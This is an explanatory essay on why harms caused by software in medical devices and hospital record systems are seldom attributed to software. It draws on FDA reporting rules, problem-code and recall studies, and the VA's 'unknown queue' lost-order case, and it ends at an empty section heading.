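# Why harms caused by software are so rarely attributed to the software

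## What counts as harm caused by software, and how it reaches the record

Software runs or informs much of the equipment that people's lives depend on, including hospital drug pumps, the systems that send doctors' orders to the pharmacy, and aircraft brakes and autopilots. When someone is hurt in such a setting, someone else usually has to record what happened and, eventually, why. That person seldom names software as the cause, and more often names a nurse, a pilot or a broken part, or gives no cause. Software may rarely do harm, or it may do a fair amount of harm that people don't notice, don't report, or attribute to something else. To tell which is true, we need to define the harm and know something about how it comes to be recorded.

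Harm counts as caused by software if different behavior or design of the software would have prevented it or made it less likely. Other causes may have contributed too. If a nurse types a wrong number and the software accepts it without a warning, the typing error and the lack of a warning can both be causes of the resulting injury.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson points out in a column for Communications of the ACM that a program cannot burn or explode. It sends signals, and people get hurt only when something physical acts on them. Her example is the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. In a hospital, it is often a person reading a screen who acts on the signal. Witnesses therefore see a pump, a rocket or a nurse do something wrong, but do not see the program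 behind it.

### Five routes to one overdose

Suppose a hospital patient receives far too much of a painkiller. Software could have contributed in at least five ways, which might all look much the same at the bedside. The examples are invented.

The most familiar cause of harm from software is a coding defect, a programmer's mistake that makes the program do something its designers didn't intend. For example, a nurse enters a rate of 2.5 millilitres an hour into a pump and quickly corrects a digit, but the program drops the decimal point and the pump runs at 25 millilitres an hour.

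A program can also correctly implement a wrong specification. For example, the designers of a dose calculator might base the dose on body weight and forget about kidney function. A patient with failing kidneys would then get a dose meant for someone with healthy kidneys. A tester who compared the program with its specification would find no error.

Bad data or configuration can also cause harm. For example, a pharmacist setting up an infusion pump's drug list enters one drug at a tenth of its true strength. The pump uses that figure to calculate how much fluid to give, and delivers ten times the intended dose.

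Sometimes the fault is in the link between two systems. Suppose a doctor cancels an order for one painkiller and prescribes another in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main system for patients' records and clinicians' orders. The cancellation never reaches the pharmacy's separate system, so the patient gets both drugs. An engineer who examines either system alone sees it working normally.

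Finally, a design can make use errors more likely. A use error is a user action that leads to an unintended result, whether or not the design contributed to it. Here the dose box switches from milligrams to milligrams per kilogram whenever the nurse opens a new patient's file. The nurse types 2, meaning 2 milligrams, and the pump prepares 2 milligrams for every kilogram the patient weighs.

Leveson thinks accidents involving software are almost never caused by the coding defects people tend to picture when they hear "software failure". According to the Communications of the ACM column, virtually all of these accidents come from unsafe requirements, and none of the hundreds that Leveson has seen over 40 years came from faulty coding of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. After an Airbus accident at Warsaw Airport, for example, the inquiry found that the braking software had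 worked according to its specification, which had not allowed for a rare situation that then arose, according to the O'Reilly textbook section *Safety requirements*.

Leveson's claim is based on one expert's experience rather than a count, and "complete" sets a high standard, because after almost any accident someone can name a requirement that would have prevented it. Even a much weaker version of the claim would matter for the record, because an investigator who checks only whether the program met its specification will find no fault with the dose calculator, and would have found none with the brakes at Warsaw.

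Under the wide definition, almost any accident near a computer can be made to look preventable by better software, so the actual software has to be compared with something a competent maker could realistically have built. People will draw that line in different places, so they will count different numbers of software-caused harms. Someone who counts only coding defects will find few such harms, and will see little wrong with a record that blames the nurse for typing 2.

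### Underreporting and misattribution

A software-caused harm can go missing from the statistics in two ways. Underreporting means that nobody files a report. For example, the overdosed patient sleeps for a day and recovers, and the staff either never realise there was an overdose or realise it and don't report it. Misattribution means that somebody files a report, but it gives the wrong cause or leaves out a real contributor. "Nurse entered incorrect dose" is true of the nurse who typed 2, but as the whole explanation it is a misattribution, because it omits the box that changed its units.

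Anyone searching the records for software problems will miss those that were never reported and those that were attributed to another cause. More reports would help with underreporting, but not with misattribution if the people writing them kept choosing causes in the same way.

### Where the harm gets written down

Much of the evidence comes from US reports on medical devices, from hospitals' own incident reports, and from aviation.

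The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, receives over two million reports a year of suspected device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, according to its *MDR Data Files*. These are adverse event reports, which are reports to a regulator or safety body that a product may have contributed to harm, or malfunctioned in a way that could. Since 1999 the public has been able to read them in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database for all the products it regulates, which was scheduled to replace MAUDE that May. According to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, the new system does not change the duty to report, but the agency is withdrawing some of the codes that reporters use.

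That duty comes from Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), which sets a low threshold on paper. A manufacturer or hospital must report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. "Caused or contributed" covers failure, malfunction, inadequate design, manufacture, labelling and user error, so it includes all five versions of the overdose. But an injury is "serious" only if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or requires treatment to prevent permanent damage, which excludes a patient who only sleeps for a day.

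The FDA's page *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists who must report to whom. The reporting period begins when the reporter becomes aware of the event.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |
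| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Certain malfunctions | The manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |

Hospitals may report malfunctions to FDA, including software faults caught before they hurt anyone, but they don't have to. Physicians' offices have no duty to report at all, and individual doctors and patients report only if they choose to.

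Manufacturers and importers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications "or otherwise perform as intended". That definition doesn't clearly cover the dose calculator, which did exactly what its designers wanted. If a wrong dose from it kills a patient, the event is reportable as inadequate design. If a pharmacist spots the wrong dose in time, the manufacturer has to decide whether the program malfunctioned. A strict reading could support calling it a malfunction, since performance specifications include every claim on the device's label.

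Machine learning makes harm from software harder to record. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, note that the FDA's reporting system grew out of one for hardware such as stents and hip implants. An AI system may learn from one population of patients and then perform poorly on another, even though no part is broken and no line of code is wrong. Babic and colleagues argue that the usual categories of malfunction do not fit this problem well.

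Under Part 803, nobody has to report an event if a person qualified to make a medical judgment could reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. The regulation's examples of qualified people are physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers. If a report is filed, the manufacturer must investigate the event and evaluate its cause (*If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, current eCFR). Filing a report is not an admission that the device was at fault.

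A finished report identifies a device, describes the event in free text, and carries one or more problem codes, which are standard labels for what went wrong, such as "Computer Software Problem." The codes take some skill to apply, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has published guidance on choosing them. The worked examples in IMDRF (2026) include a powered wheelchair that moves out of control and an AI program that fails on a chest X-ray. Software is almost the only possible cause of the X-ray failure, but a reporter could describe the wheelchair's movement accurately without asking whether a motor or a program caused it. A report can therefore identify the device without identifying the software as the cause. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about deaths: a death that occurs while someone is using a device may not be caused by it, and even a death the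 device did cause may have nothing to do with the AI inside.

Hospital incident reports are internal documents. A nurse, pharmacist or doctor who sees something go wrong fills in a form, choosing a category such as "medication" or "fall" and describing the event for a manager or safety team. Filing is often voluntary in practice. The reports can cover near misses and minor injuries that fall below FDA's reporting threshold, as well as problems with health IT, the computer systems that hospitals use for records, orders, prescriptions and results. Many are never shared outside the hospital. One channel for sharing information externally is MedSun, a network through which over 300 clinical facilities report device problems to the agency, according to FDA (2026).

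In aviation, a public body investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings about the cause. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the agency that regulates airlines. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can also send voluntary, confidential reports of less serious events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. These reports far outnumber the in-depth accident investigations, but each is mostly one person's account of what happened.

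### From harms to records

Before any of these records can name software as the cause of a harm, someone has to notice the harm, someone has to report it, and someone has to name the software in the report. The number of records to expect is a product:

records naming software = harms × P(noticed) × P(reported, if noticed) × P(software named, if reported)

"Harms" means harms caused by software, and P is probability. "Noticed" means that someone recognises an injury that needs explaining, rather than seeing only a sick patient getting sicker, even if they don't yet suspect the software. Underreporting lowers the first two probabilities, and misattribution lowers the last.

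Suppose software causes 1,000 harms, and the probabilities that a harm is noticed, that a noticed harm is reported, and that a report names the software are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 (invented figures). People would notice 500 of the harms, report 50 of those, and name the software in five of the reports. The record would lose 500 harms at the noticing step, 450 at the reporting step and only 45 at the naming step. But because the probabilities multiply, perfect naming would raise the total from 5 records to 50, as would perfect reporting.

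Now suppose there were only 40 harms and each of the three probabilities was 0.5. That also gives 5 records. Five harms would give the same count if each probability were 1. Someone who has only the 5 records cannot tell whether there were 1,000 harms, 40 or 5, so a low count alone doesn't show how often software does harm.

Estimating the number of harms from the number of records means dividing the records by the product of the probabilities, so small uncertainties in the probabilities compound. If each probability in the first example could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the 5 records could correspond to anywhere from 125 to 8,000 harms.

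The share of reports that name software as a cause can also understate its role. Suppose that alongside the 50 reports of software-caused harm there are 4,950 reports of harms in which software played no part. Software then appears as a cause in 5 of the 5,000 reports, or 0.1%. If those other harms are easier to see, with a probability of 0.9, and more likely to be reported once seen, with a probability of 0.5, the 4,950 reports would represent 11,000 harms. Software would then have contributed to 1,000 of the 12,000 harms, a little over 8%.

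FDA warns on its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page that the number of reports cannot by itself support conclusions about whether a problem exists, how severe it is or how often it happens. Its page *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* gives the reasons: underreporting, inaccurate reports, no verification that the device caused the event, and no information about how often people use the device. Without the number of uses or patients exposed, researchers cannot turn a count of reports into a rate.

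The formula also simplifies real counts. Some people report software that did nothing wrong, so the 5 records might not all be genuine. FDA explains to people who download MAUDE data that one event can appear up to four times if a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer all report it. A single summary report can also cover many events. The probabilities depend on the kind of harm. A sudden death in an operating theatre is far more likely to be noticed and reported than a slightly wrong dose over several weeks, so a researcher can learn little about one from the reporting rate for the other.

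## How often software is named in reports of harm

Most studies have found that fewer than one percent of reports of harm name software, and some have found far fewer. The studies searched different records and defined software differently, so it is hard to interpret any of their figures without knowing how the search was done.

### Reports by hospital staff

The best-known count concerns electronic health records (EHRs). *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm* (Howe, Adams and colleagues, 2018) is based on a search of 1.735 million safety reports from 2013 to 2016. Staff, mostly nurses, entered the reports voluntarily at 571 healthcare facilities in Pennsylvania and a large hospital system outside the state, according to PSQH's *Study: Usability of EHRs May Contribute to Patient Harm*. Of the 1.735 million reports, 1,956 (0.11%) named a major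 EHR vendor or product and described possible harm to a patient, and 557 (0.03%) explicitly linked the harm to the system's usability, as WBUR (2018) reported. Usability problems here are design problems, for example in data entry, screen displays or default values.

Two usability experts reviewed the reports. According to HealthExec's *Issues in EHR usability contribute to patient harm*, "possible harm" covered cases ranging from a patient who needed extra monitoring to one who could have died.

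The search was conservative. ECRI's *EHR Usability May Contribute to Patient Harm; Further Research Warranted* (2018) explains that a report had to mention one of the top five EHR vendors and contain explicit language about usability. In the earlier example, a nurse typed 2 into a box that had switched to milligrams per kilogram. A report that "the computer changed the units" would not count, because it doesn't name the vendor. A report that the nurse "entered the wrong dose" in a named product might be one of the 1,956 but not one of the 557. If the hospital had bought its system from a smaller company, the report would be among the 1.735 million but could not be counted. Howe and colleagues thought a national study would probably find more, according to Lagasse's *EHR usability not just a pain point for doctors*.

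The count of 557 may also be slightly too high. The experts judged what staff had written, not the software itself, and in a few reports staff may have blamed a system that had nothing to do with the harm. The 1.735 million reports also include events that hurt nobody, so 0.03% is a share of safety reports, not of harms.

Researchers at the same center got a very different figure from a narrower set of reports. They reviewed 9,000 reports about children from three healthcare systems, all likely to involve both medication and an EHR, and confirmed a usability problem in 3,243, or 36%, according to MedStar Health's *Additional Safety Measures Recommended After Study Finds EHR Usability Issues Pose Risk* (2018). AHRQ, the US healthcare research agency that helped fund the work, notes that nearly 20% of the 3,243 problems may have harmed patients. MedStar puts the number at 609, or 6.8% of the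 9,000 reports.

That is about 200 times the 0.03% in the larger study. Much of the difference must come from choosing reports that were likely to involve an EHR, so the 36% does not apply to hospital reports in general. But the researchers also looked for usability problems themselves rather than for a vendor's name. An earlier query of Pennsylvania's reporting system suggests that requiring a vendor's name lowers the count. Marella and other analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority looked for reports related to any kind of EHR technology and analysed 3,099 of them, more than the 1,956 that Howe and colleagues found with vendor names.

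### Reports to FDA

The share is about as low in FDA's MAUDE database. Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2012), in *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology*, searched 899,768 reports from January 2008 to July 2010 for problems with health IT. The search returned 1,100 results, and 678 remained after they removed duplicates and unrelated reports, or 0.08% of the reports searched. Those 678 reports described 436 separate events. Patients were harmed in 46 of them, and the researchers linked four deaths to health IT problems. Almost half of the events were hazardous circumstances.

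The number of reports was likely to be low regardless of how much harm the software caused. The FDA has mostly not regulated hospital record systems as medical devices, so in most cases nobody has had to report problems with them to the agency.

Magrabi and colleagues counted 712 problems in the 436 events and classed 96% as problems with the machine and only 4% as problems between the machine and its user. Hospital reports can show almost the opposite. *Exploring the Use of Persuasive System Design Principles*, a review of systems for reporting medication incidents, describes a study in which Adams and colleagues read 2,700 reports by hand. They found 1,508 medication errors associated with IT and related 97% of these errors to usability, including data entry, alerts and poor support for the way staff work.

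Some of this gap arises because the two teams sorted problems differently. Who is reporting, and why, may also matter. A nurse writing to a hospital safety team has reason to describe a confusing screen. Someone reporting a malfunction to FDA has to describe a device that failed to perform as intended, which fits a frozen screen better than a confusing one. If so, MAUDE is a poor place to look for the fifth route to the overdose, the dose box that changed its units.

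The smallest share comes from *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (Ceross and Bergmann, 2021), which found 215 reports under software product codes among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000. The paper studied "software as a medical device", meaning software that counts as a device without accompanying hardware. More than a third of the products it found were programs that calculate an index from recordings of brain activity.

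They identified such products by the 32 FDA product codes whose names include the word "software." A product code gives the type of device, not what went wrong with it. A report about the pump that dropped a decimal point would have the product code for infusion pumps, so it would not be among the 215. A report about standalone software would also be missing if the name of its product code didn't include the word. Ceross and Bergmann acknowledge that their count does not include all software-related events.

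Products of this kind were also rare, making up only 515 of the 2.6 million devices (0.02%) in FDA's device registry, so one would expect few reports about them. We can't tell from the 215 reports how often software inside pumps, pacemakers and scanners does harm.

### Why problem codes hide software

Problem codes ought to be more useful, because they describe what went wrong whatever the type of device. Liao, Crosby and colleagues at the FDA sorted device events from 2011 to 2021 by type of problem and put 77,111 of them, or 0.6%, under computer or software issues. Their slides, *Medical device report analyses*, do not represent an agency position.

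They also found that most device events had no impact on the patient. *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics* reports a similar pattern in a larger set of data. Manufacturers submitted more than 4.4 million initial reports between September 2019 and December 2022, of which about two-thirds were for malfunctions and just over 13,500 were for deaths. Software's share of device reports therefore mostly reflects its share of malfunctions.

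The bigger difficulty is that most problem codes describe a symptom, like the wheelchair's uncontrolled movement, rather than its cause. The international coding system has 27 top-level categories of device problem, one of which is for software, including AI systems, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

openFDA, the agency's public data service, counts how often each code appears. For reports that FDA received between 7 June and 5 October 2026, the 100 commonest codes appear about 1.5 million times in all. "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" is the commonest, with 250,506 uses. "Computer Software Problem" is 27th, with 10,231. Many of the codes above and below it are compatible with a software fault:

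| Problem code | Uses | Some possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings | 250,506 | A bad sensor, a spoiled test strip, a wrong calculation |
| Wireless Communication Problem | 54,517 | A weak signal, a broken antenna, a program that drops the connection |
| Device Alarm System | 32,720 | A dead speaker, a bad sensor, a wrong alarm threshold in the program |
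| Pumping Stopped | 26,996 | A worn motor, a blocked tube, a program that halts the pump |
| Unintended Movement | 21,175 | A loose joint, a faulty motor, a wrong command |
| Key or Button Unresponsive/not Working | 11,219 | A worn key, a frozen program |
| Unexpected Shutdown | 3,593 | A flat battery, a crash |

Four of the 100 codes plainly name software. Besides "Computer Software Problem", they are "Computer Operating System Problem" (14,279 uses), "Application Program Problem" (4,477) and "Unintended Application Program Shut Down" (3,787). Together, the four codes have 32,774 uses, or 2.2% of the total. The share of reports could differ because one report can carry several codes. These figures also exclude any software codes outside the top 100.

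The seven codes in the table were used about 400,000 times. If software caused the problem in one in ten of those cases, and none of the reports already had a software code, software's share would rise from 2.2% to 4.8%. If software caused the problem in every case, its share would be 29%, which is certainly too high, because some of the problems come from failed sensors and spoiled test strips. The codes don't contain enough information to narrow the range much further.

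Reporters often can't give even a symptom. They used the codes "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem", "Insufficient Device Problem Information" and "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" a total of 101,798 times, three times as often as the four software codes. The four codes that most clearly point to the user, which cover wrong settings, wrong procedures, and problems in using or handling the device, total 26,252 uses, slightly fewer than the software codes. In this database, at least, reporters who don't name software more often describe what the device did than point to the user.

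Software's share also depends on what else people report. Three of the codes are for implants that failed to fuse with bone or lost their hold on it, which nobody would expect a programming error to cause. These codes account for 229,652 uses, or 15% of the total, enough to keep software's share low even if reporters coded every software fault correctly. The mix of reports can also change quickly. In an earlier openFDA tally, the code for incorrect results had 161,618 uses, about 89,000 fewer than in the later one, while the four software codes had 30,957, almost the same. A surge in reports of incorrect results can therefore lower software's share even when the software codes are used as often as before.

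The way symptom codes conceal software is easier to see in devices that exist to process data. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for clinical calculators and data-processing modules lists 710 reports from 2020 to 2025. The most common code, for incorrect results, appears in 211 of them, and "Computer Software Problem" appears in 101. Some of the incorrect results may have come from wrong input data, but the program is also an obvious possible cause, and the code for incorrect results doesn't mention it.

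*A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* attributes 17 of 70 adverse events (24%) to software failures. The descriptions usually presented these failures as wrong instructions, error codes or communication errors, so a reader who looked only for the word "software", rather than for causes, could easily have missed some of them. Another 15 events were alarm failures, for which the study gives faulty software as one possible cause. All 70 events came from the most serious class of pump recall, so the 24% is not a figure for pumps in general.

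### Software in recalls

In a recall, a manufacturer removes or corrects a device that does not comply with the laws FDA enforces, usually because it is defective or a risk to health. The manufacturer has to give a reason for the recall and normally investigates the cause first, so recall records often contain an engineering explanation that the person who filed the first report could not have given.

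Software is much more prominent in recalls than in event reports. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) analysed 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 and attributed 778 of them, or 14.7%, to software. They also compared recalls with MAUDE event reports from the same years, using a wider category of computer-related failures that includes electronics, batteries, sensors and displays. These failures accounted for 22.9% of recalls but only 6.5% of event reports (75,267 of 1,154,451).

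The two figures come from different methods. For recalls, the researchers searched the manufacturers' written explanations for 461 computer-related keywords and then read the results. For event reports, they relied on the problem codes. The codes could therefore explain part of the gap, and Alemzadeh and colleagues recommended that FDA change its list of codes to reflect causes more precisely, especially for computer-related failures.

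Even the recall explanations did not always mention software. In 94 recalls, the manufacturer fixed the problem with new software, but the stated reason described a symptom and contained none of the 461 terms, so the keyword search missed them. The researchers found these recalls by searching other fields, including the description of the remedy, for words such as "update" and "upgrade."

Earlier studies found smaller shares. Fu, in a chapter on medical device software for the National Academies, cites 6% of recalls for 1983 to 1997 and 11.3% for 1999 to 2005. The newest large count, by Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found software root causes in 3,715 of 43,100 recalls, or 9%, which looks like a fall. It covers devices that FDA cleared as equivalent to a product already on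 the market, the usual route for devices of moderate risk.

The fall may not be real, because Chen and colleagues used the root cause given in each record, while Alemzadeh and colleagues read the explanations. In Chen and colleagues' data, 9,639 recalls mention software in the record or the device's name, but many of these have a vaguer root cause: 1,405 have "device design", 1,115 "other" and 608 "under investigation by firm." If all of those were software problems, the share would be 16%. Some surely weren't, since a record can mention software in passing. Across all 43,100 recalls, about a quarter have a root cause of "other", "under investigation", "pending" or "unknown", so a recall record doesn't always identify a cause.

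The two teams also seem to have counted different things. One recall can cover many products, such as several sizes of the same device. Alemzadeh and colleagues merged duplicate entries, which reduced 13,413 records to 5,294 recalls. Chen and colleagues' total is too large to be a count of recalls merged this way. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counts only 3,934 recalls of all devices in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

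### What recalls can tell us about harm

The higher share in recalls is good evidence that software failures in medical devices are not rare. It is weaker evidence that injuries from software are not rare, because a recall records a defect, which need not have injured anyone. Wallace and Kuhn, in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, analysed 15 years of software failures that led to recalls, and none of those failures had caused a death or an injury. Of the computer-related recalls that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, the FDA put 90.5% in its middle class, for devices that might cause temporary or reversible harm or carry only a remote chance of serious harm.

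Software's share of recalls could exceed its share of injuries for other reasons too. A recall counts once whether it affects 11 devices or 100,000. Software was behind 64% of the computer-related recalls in Alemzadeh and colleagues' study but only 19% of the devices those recalls covered. Software is also relatively easy to correct. Manufacturers dealt with 80% of the software recalls by releasing a new version or a patch, whereas a faulty circuit or battery often meant returning or replacing the device. A company might be quicker to recall a device it can fix with an update than one a surgeon has to remove from a patient. None of these studies measured this tendency, but it would inflate software's share of recalls.

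However, recalls miss some kinds of software-caused harm. A manufacturer is unlikely to recall a pump because one hospital's pharmacist entered the wrong drug strength, or an EHR because its messages fail to reach one hospital's pharmacy system. And some software problems that companies do act on involve deaths. In October 2026 MedTech Dive reported that Philips had updated the instructions for its Lumify ultrasound system, which had been linked to four deaths. A software issue can delay the system's use where there is no Wi-Fi or cellular signal.

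Devices with many recalls and hardly any reports are the hardest to interpret. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 15 safety-critical recalls of systems that process medical images, covering about 15,000 devices. The faults included wrongly oriented images, incomplete data and wrong scales. In the same six years, MAUDE had only five computer-related reports on these systems, one of a death and four of malfunctions. By contrast, pacemakers, defibrillators and infusion pumps accounted for 392 reported deaths from computer-related failures, a category that again includes batteries and electronics.

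Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the 392 deaths to the large number of these devices in use for critical conditions. They treat the scarcity of reports on imaging as a sign of inaccuracy and underreporting in MAUDE. That is plausible, but the companies may also have found the faults before anyone was hurt, or radiologists may have noticed that an image was the wrong way round. An unnoticed error might lead to a missed tumour or treatment on the wrong side, and the doctor who discovered this months later might have no reason to suspect the image software. The recall and report counts would be the same in all these cases.

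The comparison suggests only that software causes a larger share of device failures than the problem codes indicate, perhaps several times larger. It is still unknown how many of the software failures missing from the codes injured someone, and the recall figures are all consistent with most software faults being caught early or doing little damage.

### Harm that software prevents

Health IT also prevents harm, but reports of harm can't show this because nobody files a report about an injury that the software prevented. For example, a system can reject a tenfold overdose, or warn a doctor about an allergy that another doctor recorded years ago. *Improving usability of Electronic Health Records in a UK Mental Health setting* cites earlier research that consistent use of EHRs can reduce the rate of medical errors, though it summarises that research only briefly and doesn't give the size of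 the reduction. It adds that clinicians who find the records disorganised or complex may not complete them consistently, which reduces the benefit and can contribute to harm.

Suppose a hospital using paper orders has 100 wrong doses a month. It installs an ordering system that prevents 60 of them, but a confusing dose box causes 10 new ones. The total falls to 50, though the software still caused 10 of those. Incident reports can include at most these 50 errors, not the 60 that the system prevented. The hospital therefore has to compare error rates with and without the system to judge whether it was worth buying, but it needs to know about the 10 new errors to decide whether to fix the dose box.

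## Why a software failure is hard to notice when it does harm

Software failures that leave a system apparently working can hurt patients for months before anyone suspects the software. Outages are much easier to notice. When a hospital's record system goes down, everyone on the ward knows within minutes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 medical centers for former members of the armed forces, began installing a new electronic health record (EHR) system in 2020. The first five sites to use it had 360 outages, severe degradations and functionality issues, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026).

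### Wrong output that looks right

A program that miscalculates a dose shows the wrong number in the same box and typeface as a right one. A nurse can spot the error only by already knowing roughly what the dose should be. A tenfold error in the dose of a familiar drug might stand out, but a 20% error probably won't. Errors in stored records are also hard to spot. Federal watchdogs warned that conflicts with VA's new software may have put mistakes into the medication records of nearly 250,000 patients, as Shane (2024) reported in *More pharmacy problems endanger future of VA's health records system*.

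Incomplete information can look right too. The ECRI white paper *How to Identify and Address Unsafe Conditions Associated with Health IT* (Wallace, Zimmer and colleagues, 2013) describes a hospital whose electronic drug list cut off the ends of its morphine entries. A cancer patient had two morphine orders, one for a slow-release form every 12 hours and one for a smaller, fast-acting dose when pain broke through. Both appeared on the list as "morphine". When the patient complained of pain, staff gave both at once, and the patient stopped breathing.

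Staff resuscitated the patient, and the hospital traced the mistake to the display. It then found other drugs whose entries lost their dosing information in the same way. But the injury was sudden and dramatic, and it followed directly from something staff had just read on a screen. If the patient had only slept heavily, staff would have had much less reason to look at the list again.

### Missing notes and orders

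An omission is harder to spot because there is no wrong number to question. Wallace and colleagues describe an EHR company that told its customers about a defect in its emergency department software that kept physicians' notes about medications from reaching patients' charts. Anyone who opened the chart later would have seen no note, as if the physician had never written one. Hospitals may therefore have recorded any resulting incidents as medication omissions, though Wallace and colleagues only suggest that this mistake was likely and do not document a case of it.

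A missing message can also cause an overdose. In another of Wallace and colleagues' cases, a physician stopped a patient's blood thinner after seeing a clotting test. The stop order never reached the pharmacy system, and the patient received eight extra doses, all of which looked correct to the pharmacy. The case is nearly the same as the fourth of the invented routes to an overdose, in which a cancelled painkiller stays active in the pharmacy's system.

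### The unknown queue

The VA's new electronic health record lost orders on a much larger scale. The fullest account is the VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022).

The first hospital to use the system was Mann-Grandstaff in Spokane, Washington, which switched over on 24 October 2020. To order a scan or an appointment, a doctor had to choose a location from a drop-down list. Each kind of order worked only with the locations that the maker, Cerner, had matched to it, but the list also included unmatched locations. If the doctor picked one of those, the system accepted the order as successful but sent it to a holding list called the unknown queue. The intended clinic never received the order, the doctor got no warning, and hospital staff could not see the queue.

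Patients were the first to notice, when some asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported lost orders to Cerner, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 of them. The total still passed 11,000 by June 2021, including 8,531 orders for radiology and 2,512 for other services. Patients who don't know that a doctor has ordered a follow-up visit can't ask why it hasn't happened.

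VA clinicians then reviewed 1,286 of the orders and identified 149 adverse events: 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. On VA's scale, a "minor" event involves no injury, no longer stay and no higher level of care, so most of the 149 were delays without a lasting injury. The Inspector General did not independently verify these figures. The reviewers could find the harms because they had a list of lost orders and could check what had happened to each patient. Incident reporting instead starts with a patient who has visibly come to harm.

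VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, disputed much of this. He wrote that "the primary reason an order may go unfulfilled is human error", such as a data entry error, and that the queue was a failsafe working as designed. He also argued that the radiology orders should not count, because they were for walk-in patients and clinicians had created them by mistake. He said the other 2,512 built up because VA and Cerner had both failed to check the queue.

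The Inspector General agreed that the queue worked as intended but rejected the rest. VA's old system triggered an alert for an invalid order and prevented the doctor from signing it, so VA had already been using a realistic alternative design. By the definition used here, the software caused the harms even though it worked as its designers intended, and even if a doctor had picked the wrong menu item.

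One of Remy's requests, for a count of unfilled orders under the old system, deserved a better answer. The Inspector General declined it, saying that the old system didn't accept invalid orders. But orders can go unfilled in other ways, and without that count it is hard to say whether patients missed more care overall after the switch.

Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. In June 2022 the head of VA's EHR program told the Inspector General's staff that the queue held 28 orders on average. The staff had checked that morning and found 522 across six medical centers. (Remy's letter gives 28 as the average for Mann-Grandstaff alone.) The following month VA's top patient safety expert told senators the problem was still not fully resolved, Stars and Stripes (2022) reported. By December Oracle, which had bought Cerner, said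 it had completed a fix, according to Stars and Stripes. In February 2023 the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation to evaluate the queue, marking it as implemented. It had already closed its other recommendation, to review why Cerner never told VA about the queue, as not implemented.

VA also warned 41,500 veterans that the new system may have delayed their care, according to The Spokesman-Review's *VA postpones rollout of computer system tested in Spokane until mid-2023*. In 2023 the department disclosed that the system had played a role in more than 4,400 known harms of all kinds, and later confirmed that these included six deaths, The Spokesman-Review reported.

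VA paused new installations of its health record system in April 2023, according to GAO. In 2025, staff at one site told the VA Office of Inspector General (2025) that they had to track referrals to outside providers by hand to make sure patients got the care they needed. Installations resumed in April 2026 and had reached 11 more medical centers by September, according to Orto's congressional testimony, *Beyond Go-Live*. That autumn, an association of VA physicians and dentists called for another pause and for independent safety reviews (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system*).

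### Faults that disappear on a second try

In March 2021 a doctor ordered an appointment with a clinical pharmacist for a patient with uncontrolled diabetes, but the order went to the unknown queue. More than a year later the doctor placed a new order, which went through, and the patient was seen in May 2022. Anyone who tested the system by repeating the order then would have concluded that it worked, and might reasonably have guessed that someone had forgotten to book the first appointment.

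Many faults appear only under particular conditions. The invented pump in the first section loses a decimal point when the nurse quickly corrects a digit. An engineer who types 2.5 without making a correction will see the pump run at 2.5 millilitres an hour, however many times they try. To reproduce the fault, the engineer would need to know which keys the nurse pressed, how fast, and which software version was running. Wallace and colleagues recommend that hospitals find out the software version and which screen the user was looking at, but note that many incident forms are not set up to collect information about health IT.

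Trying the same product in another hospital may not reveal the harm either. Wallace and colleagues cite three studies of children's hospitals that had adopted the same system for entering orders. Deaths rose in one hospital, stayed level in another, and stayed level or fell in several more. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, thought that differences in how the hospitals installed and used the system might explain this. The hospitals may have differed in other ways too, but a good record at one hospital is weak evidence of how the system will perform at another.

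### Harm that comes later, through someone's decision

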